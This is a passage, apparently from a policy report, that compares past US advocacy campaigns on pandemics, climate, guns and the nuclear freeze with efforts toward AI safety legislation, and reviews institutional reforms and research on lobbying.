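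Most of the money came from Protect Our Future, a super PAC that Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, largely financed. Individual supporters of effective altruism together gave perhaps $900,000 directly to the campaign.

| Outside group | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Our Future | Support Flynn | $10.45 million |
| Protect Our Future | Attack Andrea Salinas | $0.94 million |
| House Majority PAC, close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi | Support Flynn | About $1 million |
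| Justice Unites Us | Canvass for Flynn | More than $0.8 million |
| BOLD PAC, the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus | Support Salinas | $1.4 million |

The figures for Protect Our Future come from ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* (2022), and those for Justice Unites Us come from Salem Reporter's *House Democrats’ PAC buys ads for Carrick Flynn in CD6*. Published totals for Flynn's outside support range from about $12.3 million to $13 million, mostly because only some include spending on attacks against Salinas.

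Salinas, a state legislator, won the Democratic primary with 37 per cent of the vote. Flynn came second of nine candidates with 18.5 per cent, or 13,052 votes. Outside support for him, excluding spending on attacks, came to about $940 per vote he received, compared with $65 for Salinas. *Early spending research and Carrick Flynn* tries applying a published model of contested primaries, in which the candidate with most of the money usually wins. Flynn had about 90 per cent of the money, which gave him roughly an 85 per cent chance of winning under the model.

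Some of the spending for Flynn helped his opponent, Andrea Salinas. BOLD PAC had recruited Salinas early but decided to spend heavily only after House Majority PAC backed Flynn, according to The Hill's *Hispanic Caucus takes a victory lap after underdog win in Oregon* (2022). The result was BOLD PAC's largest independent campaign for a single candidate up to then. Protect Our Future began attacking Salinas in the final days of the race, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022). The attacks gave local Democrats another grievance.

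The most widely discussed sympathetic post-mortem, *Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid*, attributes Carrick Flynn's loss mostly to weaknesses that a later candidate could avoid. Flynn had few local connections and little practice at talking like a politician. He grew up in Oregon but had moved back only in 2020, and he had voted in two of the previous 30 elections. Opponents portrayed him as a servant of the crypto industry, although he seems to have had little interest in crypto. His ties to effective altruism did not visibly hurt him.

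The post concludes from this that over 30 per cent of American effective altruists could have at least a 20 per cent chance of reaching Congress if they built local ties and practised. One second-place finish, with half the winner's vote, can't support that claim. Coming second in a field of nine is also less impressive for a candidate whose advertisements sometimes ran three times in an hour of television.

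A local Democratic organizer replied to the post with a harsher account. The organizer wrote that Flynn had remained an "enigma" to voters and that fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family had made contributions large enough to appear in federal records, while Salinas had received over 750 contributions from Oregonians. The organizer thought the donors would have done more for pandemic preparedness by reaching out to Salinas. In *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD-6*, a local Democrat later complained that the primary had used up money Salinas needed for the November election, which she won by less than three points.

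The supporters' reasoning matters as much as the candidate's failings. Prediction markets gave Flynn and Salinas about even odds, and some donors took this to mean that the race was close and a small gift could decide it. Even odds can also reflect a lack of information, which was the more likely explanation in a race with hardly any polls. In the comments on *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon*, an early donor wrote that he might not have given if he had known a super PAC would spend millions. His gift made much more sense for a small campaign short of cash than for one of the best-funded primary campaigns in the country.

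Flynn also probably could not have done much in office, because Republicans took the House that November and he would have been a first-term member of the minority. A pandemic law did pass the following month, when Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, attached their PREVENT Pandemics Act to the annual spending bill. The act created a White House office for pandemic preparedness but provided far less than $65 billion. The Oregon campaign played no part in passing it. Murray and Burr were senior members who already led the Senate's health committee and had a must-pass bill to use.

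Protect Our Future did better elsewhere. ProPublica lists spending for 18 candidates, and 15 of them won their primaries or advanced to the general election. Most had held office before and had local support. One of them, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, now co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI. It is impossible to know whether the group would have got anything for its $24 million, because FTX went bankrupt three days after the November election. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing FTX customers' money. A movement that had relied on one donor lost its funding, and politicians who had taken his money had to explain it.

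### Climate from cap-and-trade to subsidies

In 2009 environmental groups sought a national cap on greenhouse gas emissions, with permits that companies could trade. Their prospects looked good. President Obama supported the idea, and Democrats controlled both chambers, with 60 Senate seats for a few months. Several large environmental groups had joined companies such as General Electric and Duke Energy in the US Climate Action Partnership and agreed on an outline that included free permits for industries that might otherwise fight the bill. The House passed the Waxman-Markey bill in June 2009 by 219 to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against, but the Senate never voted on it.

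The public had other worries, though it was not hostile. In a January 2009 Pew survey, 30 per cent of Americans called global warming a top priority for the government, which put it last of 20 issues.

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, blamed the climate bill's failure on its supporters' strategy in *Naming the Problem* (2013). They had expected Republicans to follow once business and environmental groups agreed. But Republican legislators feared conservative activists and primary voters more than they valued the approval of large companies, and the partnership had no way to counter that fear. Supporters of health reform had paid for organizers in many states, and their bill became law in March 2010. Skocpol wanted climate campaigners to build a similar network, and to return the money from emissions permits to households in equal payments so that ordinary people would have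 a reason to defend the law.

Her critics thought she blamed the president too little. The climate blogger Joe Romm argued that Obama had put health reform first and never pressed the Senate hard on climate. Others stressed the recession, or the Democratic senators from coal and oil states, who had good reason to vote no however many organizers worked against them. The comparison with health reform is also weaker than it looks, because no Republican voted for the final health law and its Senate version passed with exactly 60 votes from Democrats and their allies. A climate movement would have had to keep every coal-state Democrat or win a Republican vote for each one it lost, and it's hard to see how organizers could have done that within a year.

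*The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), by Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, estimates that lobbying lowered the cap-and-trade bill's chance of passing from 55 to 42 per cent. Companies and other groups spent over $700 million lobbying on the bill. To work out which companies it would hurt, the researchers compared share prices with prices in a prediction market on whether cap-and-trade would pass. If a company's shares tended to fall when passage became more likely, investors expected it to lose from the bill. Meng and Rode then matched these expected gains and losses with lobbying reports, and found that lobbying by the expected losers had more effect per dollar than lobbying by the expected winners.

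That estimate depends on a model of how lobbying affects the odds, because nobody can observe the true probability that a single bill will pass. Still, by that estimate, hundreds of millions of dollars of lobbying lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points, and the bill would have had close to even odds without any lobbying, so lobbying was one of several causes of its failure.

Congress passed a major climate law twelve years later, in August 2022. The Inflation Reduction Act provided about $370 billion for energy and climate, mostly as tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories. It passed the Senate by 51 to 50 and the House by 220 to 207, with no Republican votes.

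By the time the Inflation Reduction Act passed in 2022, climate had the kind of activist movement that Skocpol had called for, and it had helped make the issue a priority for Democratic leaders. But other changes mattered at least as much. The law subsidized clean energy instead of capping emissions, so few groups stood to lose from it and it could pass through budget reconciliation. Democrats controlled the Senate only because they had won two runoffs in Georgia in January 2021, and without those seats the law would not have passed. The final text came from private talks between Schumer and Joe Manchin, a Democrat from coal-producing West Virginia, and was as much an insiders' bargain as the 2009 cap-and-trade bill.

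Three years later Republicans used the same procedure to end many of the credits early, in the budget bill that had briefly contained the moratorium on state AI laws. Companies had begun building factories in Republican districts with help from the credits. Supporters had hoped these factories would protect the credits, but they saved only some of them.

### Guns and organized minorities

Gun control has had majority support for decades but has seldom made much progress in Congress. In January 2013, a month after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, 85 per cent of Americans told Pew they favoured background checks for private sales and gun shows. In April, a proposal to require most of these checks got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

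Another result from the same survey helps to explain the vote. When Pew asked whether it was more important to control gun ownership or to protect gun rights, about half of the public chose control and 45 per cent chose rights. But 23 per cent of those who put rights first had given money to an organization active on gun policy, compared with 5 per cent of those who put control first. Among people committed enough to donate, supporters of gun rights therefore outnumbered supporters of gun control by about four to one. A senator who followed the majority could expect mild approval from many people but lasting anger from a smaller, well-organized group.

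In *Disarmed* (2006), Kristin Goss asked why supporters of gun control had never built a comparable movement. She found that they lacked patrons, such as foundations willing to fund organizations for many years, and that they talked about crime in general rather than something personal, such as protecting one's own children. They also pursued sweeping national laws first, which gave volunteers little to do, when smaller local victories could have drawn people in and kept them involved.

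Unlike its opponents, the National Rifle Association (NRA) gave its supporters a shared identity. Matthew Lacombe, in *Firepower* (2021), compared decades of editorials in the NRA's magazine with gun owners' letters to newspapers. The letters increasingly described gun owners as the magazine did, as responsible citizens under attack. The NRA spread this identity through clubs, training courses and competitions that people joined for reasons unrelated to politics, and could then call on its members when a bill came up.

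The NRA's campaign spending looks much less formidable. The Sunlight Foundation, which tracked money in politics, calculated that less than 1 per cent of the more than $10 million that the NRA's political committee spent on the 2012 general election went towards a result it wanted. The proposal for background checks still failed in the Senate five months later. In a 2004 study, Christopher Kenny and colleagues found that the NRA's endorsement gave Republican challengers about two points in 1994, which matters only in a close race. Most of the NRA's power probably comes from members who write to officials and vote in primaries. It is uncertain how much power it has, since senators from states with many gun owners might vote the same way if it didn't exist.

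After Sandy Hook, gun-control groups began to correct the weaknesses Goss had described. Shannon Watts started Moms Demand Action, which grew local chapters across the country and joined Everytown for Gun Safety, a group backed by Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. In June 2022, after mass shootings in Buffalo and in Uvalde, Texas, Congress passed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act with the votes of 15 Republican senators. The law tightened checks on buyers under 21 and funded state crisis programmes, but it did not require background checks on all private sales. The new groups had given Democrats more reason to pursue gun control and given negotiators some support. The NRA was also weaker after years of financial scandal, and the shootings had just happened. We can't tell from one law which of these factors was decisive.

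Mass shootings don't reliably lead to stricter gun laws. Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin studied 25 years of state legislation in *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (2020). A mass shooting raised the number of gun bills introduced in the state over the following year by about 15 per cent. It also led to more laws loosening restrictions where Republicans controlled the legislature. The researchers found no significant increase in stricter laws under Democratic legislatures.

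### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was short enough to fit on a ballot paper, and volunteers took it to town meetings, churches and city councils. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to call for an end to the arms race. That autumn ten states voted on freeze measures, and all but Arizona passed them. Polls usually found that over 70 per cent of the public supported a freeze.

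None of the measures bound the federal government. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. After Democrats gained seats in the midterms, the House passed one in May 1983 by 278 to 149. It too was non-binding, and opponents had added amendments that let both sides say it supported their position. Later that month the House voted to fund the new MX missile, and some members who had voted for the freeze voted for the missile too. The Senate set the resolution aside in October by 58 to 40. In 1984 Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, ran for president and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan.

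Congress never enacted a freeze. Scholars debate whether the campaign influenced Reagan, who entered office hostile to arms control but in 1987 signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a class of missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003). In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), Jeffrey Knopf argues more narrowly that public pressure pushed the administration to open talks on strategic weapons in 1982, sooner than it would have chosen. The timing is consistent with Knopf's claim, since the talks began in the same month as the Central Park rally.

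Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan changed his Soviet policy around January 1984, over a year before Gorbachev took power, mainly because he was alarmed at how easily a war could start by accident. Many historians think that no treaty would have followed without Gorbachev. Reagan's defenders say his arms build-up pushed the Soviets to negotiate.

Knopf's claim is the easiest to defend, because a president facing protests has a reason to start talks whatever he thinks of them. The treaty itself required a Soviet leader willing to accept it, and the American freeze campaign did not bring one to power. Activists may still have made an agreement more attractive to Reagan by showing him that the public would welcome one.

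### What AI safety has in common with each

The last column in this table is a judgement, since none of these campaigns had a control group.

| Case | Sought | Salience among voters | Effort | What passed | How much the effort explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto | Favourable federal rules | Very low | Fairshake: $196 million in 2024 and $166 million in 2026 | GENIUS Act; Clarity Act stalled | Part of the GENIUS Act |
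| Pandemics | A champion in Congress and $65 billion | Low | About $13 million for one candidate | A modest law, without the funding | Almost nothing |
| Climate | A cap on emissions | Low in 2009, higher among Democrats by 2022 | Business coalition, then a mass movement | No cap; subsidies in 2022, partly repealed | Some of the 2022 law |
| Guns | Universal background checks | High for an organized minority | NRA membership against newer groups | Nothing in 2013; a narrow law in 2022 | Much of the blocking, some of the 2022 law |
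| Nuclear freeze | A halt by both superpowers | High for about two years | Volunteers, referendums, protests | A non-binding House resolution | The resolution; perhaps earlier talks |

NDTV Profit (2026) gives Fairshake's 2026 figure and those of the AI networks that have copied its methods. Like crypto, AI safety is a technical subject that about 1 per cent of voters put first, and it has a few rich donors on each side. But crypto's example fits Leading the Future better than Public First, because Fairshake faced no opponent of its own size in 2024 and asked politicians for something that had no visible downside for their voters. Advocates of audits want to impose duties on companies that can spend just as much to stop them.

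The resemblance to pandemic preparedness is closer, and some of the same people are involved. Both causes aim to prevent a disaster that most voters rarely think about, and both have drawn money from outside the districts where it was spent. A first-time candidate who supports AI safety and has a single large donor would face the attacks that defeated Flynn. But no industry lobbied against preparing for pandemics, so the path that Murray and Burr took would be harder for an AI bill.

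The 2009 fight over climate legislation is the best guide to how Congress would handle a frontier safety law, which would also put its costs on a few companies and spread its benefits thinly over everyone. Anthropic sides with the law's supporters, as Duke Energy sided with environmental groups. Skocpol's account suggests that corporate support will not win over Republicans in Congress if their primary voters object, though so far Republican voters are more worried about AI than they were about carbon. Congress passed climate legislation through reconciliation in 2022, but that route is mostly closed to an audit requirement.

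Polls on AI look like polls on guns, with broad support for regulation but little sign that the issue decides votes. Opponents of AI regulation have money but nothing like the NRA's membership, and the NRA's record suggests that members are a more durable source of strength. Nobody has organized supporters of AI safety at that scale either, so whichever side first builds chapters that last between elections would have an advantage that advertising can't easily match. Research on mass shootings suggests that a disaster might not help advocates of AI safety, since a legislature that dislikes regulation may respond to an AI incident by passing a law it already wanted, including one that overrides state AI laws.

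The nuclear freeze campaign most resembles proposals to halt advanced AI, such as the Sanders and Casar bill. Both make a simple demand about a frightening subject, and both have to answer the objection that a rival power wouldn't stop. Forsberg answered it by asking both the United States and the Soviet Union to halt, which Congress could recommend but only the two governments could agree to. Audits and incident reports don't require China's agreement, so a campaign for them could win binding rules in Washington.

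## Reforming institutions and persuading sitting officials

A campaign for audits and incident reports can try to change the institutions that members of Congress work in, or to persuade the members themselves, without replacing any of them.

Institutional reform means changing the rules, powers or expertise of government. The term covers reforms as different as an office that tests AI models and a new way of electing city commissioners. Some reforms would help a safety law pass or work within a couple of years, while others would at best slightly improve government decisions over decades.

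### Expertise inside government

From 1974 to 1995 Congress had its own technical analysts, in the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw the office, which produced about 750 reports. Republicans stopped funding it after they won both chambers in 1994, which saved about $22 million a year. They never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could reopen it by funding it again. House Democrats proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out.

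In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the Office of Technology Assessment stayed neutral because it served many committees with different interests. Neutrality made its work credible, but may also explain why so few members fought to save it. Its major reports often took more than a year, which would be too slow for advice on AI models that developers replace every few months.

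The nearest thing to an OTA for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an executive-branch body in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Biden administration set it up as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. No statute requires it to exist. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

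A statute would stop a commerce secretary from abolishing CAISI with a memo, but it wouldn't guarantee the centre funding, as the OTA's supporters learned. The administration can also hold back funds that Congress has approved. Lofgren accuses it of doing this to science agencies and wants spending laws to be "more prescriptive", according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

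CAISI also sees only what companies agree to show it. A bill by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, would have the centre track how much AI research AI systems can do on their own. Its evaluators could ask developers how much of that research no human had reviewed. But Harrigan's office said participation would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*, so a developer with something to hide could decline. Neither bill is a significant safety law by itself, though an experienced testing centre would make an audit law easier to enforce.

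### Select committees, caucuses and chairs

The June draft of the federal AI bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House or Senate could bring the work together by creating a select committee just for AI. The idea has had support in both parties. Obernolte was pushing for a House select committee by 2025 (Axios, 2025), and Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, took the idea to Jeffries in September 2026, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

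In the Senate, Gallego was working on a similar proposal. In late November, Democrats there were still debating the fastest way to act, according to AP's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted a joint committee of both chambers, challenged Schumer for the party leadership and lost on 1 December. Lau and colleagues wrote that Schumer had not taken a position on the idea. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, backs the joint version as a way to deal with automated AI research in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*.

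Such a committee's usefulness would depend mostly on whether it could send bills to the floor. In June 2002 the House created a select committee to write the bill for a Department of Homeland Security, drawing on recommendations from a dozen standing committees. The House passed the bill five weeks later. Speaker Nancy Pelosi set up a select committee on global warming in 2007, but it could only hold hearings, not write legislation, because John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, defended his committee's jurisdiction. The Waxman-Markey climate bill advanced only after Henry Waxman took Dingell's chairmanship by 137 votes to 122. Republicans closed the select committee in 2011.

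Incoming chairs are now lobbying against an AI panel for the same reason as Dingell. If Jeffries placates them by creating a panel without power over bills, it might produce little besides hearings. The Wall Street Journal reported that earlier AI working groups had produced only basic proposals and road maps. The bipartisan House task force of 2024, for example, made 89 recommendations. But its chair and co-chair, Obernolte and Lieu, went on to sponsor the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. So even a panel without formal power may teach a few members enough to write serious bills two years later.

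The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a voluntary group of House members that began in November, also has no formal power. It can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor. It plans to endorse bipartisan bills, arrange briefings after AI incidents and connect offices with outside experts, according to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), from Rep. George Whitesides's office. It also offers a role to members who don't sit on the relevant committees.

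Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members. With the three co-chairs included, the caucus has eight Republicans out of 29 members. That is about a quarter of the House Republicans needed to override a veto, and joining the caucus doesn't commit members to vote a particular way. Three of the eight are from Utah, whose legislature had considered a frontier AI bill until the White House objected.

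The choice of ordinary committee chairs may matter more than either body. In the House, a Democratic steering committee recommends names and the party's members then vote (The Rio Times, *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). Two days after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Schumer and Jeffries to pick chairs who support binding rules, oppose preemption of stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's super PACs (Bolden, *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*).

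The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, had already criticized Jeffries over the Democratic AI commission he set up in December 2025, with Lieu, Foushee and Josh Gottheimer as co-chairs. Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office (2025) said the commission would develop expertise in partnership with the "innovation community". The news site The Lever found that the commission's members had received unusually large support from AI-linked donors, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan*. Leading the Future, for instance, endorsed Gottheimer even though he had no primary opponent.

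Lieu's record complicates this criticism. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, on 18 November. He is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure that would leave stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### Voting methods and campaign finance

Other reformers want to change how officials win their seats. With approval voting, voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, and the candidate with the most marks wins. Supporters say this stops similar candidates from splitting the vote and rewards those with broad appeal.

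Fargo, North Dakota, had a clear reason to try approval voting after a candidate won a crowded 2015 race for the city commission with about 22 per cent of the vote. Local campaigners proposed the change with help from the Center for Election Science, a non-profit whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy. That foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2018 about 64 per cent of Fargo's voters approved the change, and the city used approval voting in its 2020, 2022 and 2024 elections.

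Fargo's voters never repealed the reform, but the state legislature banned it. In 2023 legislators passed a ban on approval voting and ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates. Governor Doug Burgum vetoed the ban, and the Senate failed to override him. Legislators passed another ban in 2025, and Burgum's successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed it. Supporters of the ban wanted the same voting method across the state, much as opponents of state AI laws want a single national rule.

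St. Louis adopted approval voting for its primaries in 2020 and has kept it. Missouri's voters banned such methods in 2024, but the measure exempted the city. Reformers can therefore lower the risk that a state will overturn a city's new rules by winning allies in the state capital before they change them. Even where approval voting survives, there is little reason to expect it to produce AI laws, because it favours no particular policy.

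Campaign finance reform is more directly connected to AI, since the industry spends heavily on elections, but the courts limit what legislators can do. In 2024 about three-quarters of Maine's voters approved a $5,000 cap on donations to super PACs, and a federal judge blocked it in July 2025. A constitutional amendment would remove those limits, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers of Congress and the approval of 38 states.

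### John and MacAskill's longtermist institutions

The most ambitious proposals would give future people some form of representation. In *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill note that people not yet born can't vote, lobby or sue, although today's decisions may affect far more future people than living ones. They argue that governments neglect these people because officials know too little about the distant future, have little personal reason to care about it and work in institutions that reward quick results.

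John and MacAskill propose four remedies. Research institutions inside government would study long-term trends and keep records of past forecasts. Legislators would have to publish a "posterity impact" statement on bills, much as agencies already assess the environmental effects of large projects. Citizens chosen by lot would meet in assemblies to advise on long-term questions. Eventually, a legislative chamber, also chosen by lot, would represent future generations and have real power over laws. Random selection is meant to free the chamber's members from the pressure of the next election. John and MacAskill also discuss rewarding members according to how people judge their decisions decades later.

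Some of these proposals would be much harder to enact than others. Congress could set up a research office with an ordinary law, whereas a third chamber would require a constitutional amendment. The more power a body has, the stronger the objections to it. Future people can't say what they want or remove whoever speaks for them, so those speakers may promote their own views instead. Voters might also reasonably resent a chamber that overrides their representatives for the sake of people who don't exist yet.

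Another objection is that a short-sighted legislature would have to create these bodies and could later abolish them. In 2001, Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations, who could comment on bills and ask for time to study them. It never appointed another after his term ended in 2006. Hungary created a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008 but reduced the post to deputy ombudsman in 2012. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016 who can review how public bodies plan for the long term but can't overrule them. Its weaker powers may have helped the Welsh office last.

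Advocates may be able to argue for AI safety policy without appealing to the interests of future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even when it counts only people alive now. If they are right, sponsors of an AI audit bill can appeal to voters' own safety.

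### What lobbyists, fellows and briefings do

Lobbyists spend much of their time with officials who already agree with them. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff explain why. Legislators care about more subjects than their small staffs can handle, so a lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and vote counts helps an ally do more on one of them. This helps a sponsor such as Trahan finish a bill, but it doesn't win over the four Republican senators she would need unless some are already sympathetic and short of staff.

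Experiments give a mixed picture of how well legislators respond to direct pressure. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Matthew Camp, Michael Schwam-Baird and Adam Zelizer, reports four experiments in two state legislatures in which lobbyists approached randomly chosen legislators. The lobbying had no detectable effect on support for the bills. In a Michigan experiment by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015), phone calls from constituents raised the chance that a legislator would vote for a bill on workplace bullying by about 12 percentage points. These results suggest that organized constituents may influence legislators more than another expert lobbyist would. But both studies concern state bills that got little attention, so the effects could be smaller for a federal law that a president and a rich industry oppose.

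On 16 September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group founded by Public First's Brad Carson, wrote to senators asking for mandatory standards set by government, independent audits and a federal floor that would leave states free to go further. Trahan's November rewrite included the audits and the floor, but the letter probably explains little of this. She sits in the House, her July bill already required audits, and most Democrats already wanted a floor.

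ControlAI, a campaign group that started in Britain, meets legislators one at a time. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by its staff member Leticia García Martínez, describes meetings with members of several parties, many of whom had never heard the case for extinction risk in person. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed the group's statement, which calls for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This is good evidence that briefings win signatures, though legislators who agree to a meeting are probably easier to convince than others. Nine months later the government still had no frontier AI bill, because a few ministers decide whether to introduce one and most of the signatories are not among them.

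Expert fellowships place people with technical training inside government. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has sent scientists to congressional offices since 1973. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began with money from Open Philanthropy, places fellows who work on AI and biosecurity in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Fellows can answer questions as they come up, without having to get a meeting first. Critics say this funding lets one foundation's priorities shape the advice members of Congress receive. Many fellows stay in government afterwards, but anecdotes about their influence are hard to check, because ambitious offices are the most likely to take a fellow and might have achieved as much without one.

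Congress also arranges its own briefings. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a discussion that a House subcommittee held with AI executives and academics in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be engineering its own destruction. Other members brought up fake pornography, energy use and how to attract AI firms to their districts, and concerns this varied are hard to turn into a bill.

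In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned publicly that companies were building systems they would not be able to control. Within days Ted Cruz, who had led the Senate push for a moratorium on state AI laws, said he hoped for progress on a bill by the Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Hindustan Times reports that Cruz also shared posts questioning whether Coxon was coordinating with non-profits that donate to liberal causes. Ten House members, including three Republicans, then asked their leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that the House went into recess a day early and stayed away until after the midterms.

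### Why the status quo usually wins

The best evidence on what lobbying achieves comes from *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists. To avoid studying only well-known disputes, they picked lobbyists at random from federal disclosure reports, with the most active more likely to be chosen, and asked each about the issue they had worked on most recently. This produced 98 issues, from large trade bills to obscure payment rules. They interviewed more than 300 people between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for up to four years.

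Policy had not changed on nearly 70 per cent of the issues after two years, or on about 60 per cent after four. When policy did change, it usually changed substantially. The side that spent more on lobbying won only about half the time. The side with more allies among senior officials won nearly four times in five, although some officials may have joined the side they expected to win.

Defenders of existing policy have several advantages. They can win by stopping a bill at any one stage, while its supporters must get it through every stage. They can raise doubts about a proposal's costs, which nobody has seen yet, whereas people have already adapted to the faults of the current system. Congress also has time for only a few subjects, so most proposals fail without anyone having to defeat them.

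Money may still influence policy despite the weak result. Wealthy groups won many of the earlier fights that shaped current policy, so they may only need to keep what they have. Rich and poor organizations also often work on the same side, which makes the effect of wealth harder to see.

The status quo favors companies that oppose federal audits, because no federal law requires them, but it favors safety advocates on preemption, because Congress would have to act to remove existing state laws. Advocates therefore have better odds of protecting the Illinois audit requirement from Congress than of passing a federal one. But protecting it does nothing for voters in states without such a law, and Colorado's experience suggests that a law gains little from being the status quo until companies have begun to comply with it.

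### Should researchers become advocates?

Some advocates think the AI safety movement has too few people doing this work. In 2025 one of them used public staff lists to estimate that American organizations employed about 203 full-time researchers on AI governance and 56 advocates, or 3.6 researchers per advocate. The argument for moving researchers into advocacy is that research changes policy mainly by helping advocates, so its value depends on how many advocates there are to use it.

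Suppose each extra researcher makes every advocate 1 per cent more effective. With 56 advocates, a researcher is worth 0.56 of an advocate, so hiring another advocate would be better. With 200 advocates, the researcher would be worth two. But the 1 per cent is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. At 2 per cent, the researcher would be the slightly better hire even with 56 advocates.

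The count has other weaknesses. It came from someone whose own advocacy group had been refused funding, and it predates Public First's tens of millions of dollars. Officials also use research directly, as Wiener did when he built SB 53 on the report by Newsom's experts. But a paper can't shape a bill if no official reads it, and good researchers aren't always good lobbyists. Moving some researchers to work on particular bills would be a smaller change than turning them into advocates, and probably an easier one.

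### Speed, reversibility and who is in power

The entries in this table are judgements based on the cases above.

| Route | Time to first effect | What could undo it | Partisan cost | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in statute | One or two years | Loss of funding | Low | Congress and the president |
| House select committee | Weeks | The next House | Low if both parties take part | A House majority |
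| Approval voting | Several years | A state ban | Low at first, higher in Fargo later | Local voters, then the state |
| Body for future generations | Years to decades | Repeal or an empty post | Low for advice, high for real power | Legislators, or voters for an amendment |
| Lobbying and briefings | Months | Officials leaving or changing their minds | Low if groups brief both parties | The officials themselves |

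Democrats can create a House select committee in January without Republican votes or Trump's signature, but it would last only until the next House decides whether to renew it. A statute for CAISI would take longer but be more durable, and because it has a Republican author, it is one of the few reforms here that could pass under either party.

Lobbying lets a group approach both parties without trying to unseat anyone. Midterm polling cited by the new caucus and reported by Smalley found that 43 per cent of voters trusted neither party to manage AI, so members of either party could still take up the issue. This may be getting harder. Lofgren told FedScoop that politicization could make AI legislation trickier than bills on fusion or quantum computing. The main weakness of persuasion is that its gains depend on particular people. If a senator retires, the years spent briefing her are mostly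 lost, although her staff may take what they learned to another office.

Persuasion also has limits when the people in power don't want to listen. Trump called fears about AI a "hoax" in September. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, argues that advocates can still do useful work in such periods. They can try to raise interest, and they can look for policies that reduce AI risks while serving goals the government already has. Her examples include AI-assisted vaccine development, better monitoring of AI capabilities and preparation for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. She insists that the other benefits be genuine because she thinks advocates should not promote safety policies under false pretences.

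CAISI's survival under Trump fits her argument. It lost the word "safety" from its name but kept testing models, which an administration worried about China can value for its own reasons. This approach is limited because a government uninterested in safety will accept testing more readily than duties on developers.

Whittlestone also recommends drafting rules that can't pass yet, so that they are ready if an incident changes the politics. Baumgartner's figures give this some support, since policy on most issues didn't change for years, but usually changed a lot when it did. Preparing an audit law would include deciding what auditors should measure, which even the FRONTIER Act's supporters have yet to settle.

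## What campaign money and effort can change

For a donation to a candidate to help bring about an audit law, the money has to win votes or get the donor a hearing, officials have to act differently as a result, and enough of them have to do so for the law to change. Researchers have tested some of these steps much better than others.

### Persuading voters in November

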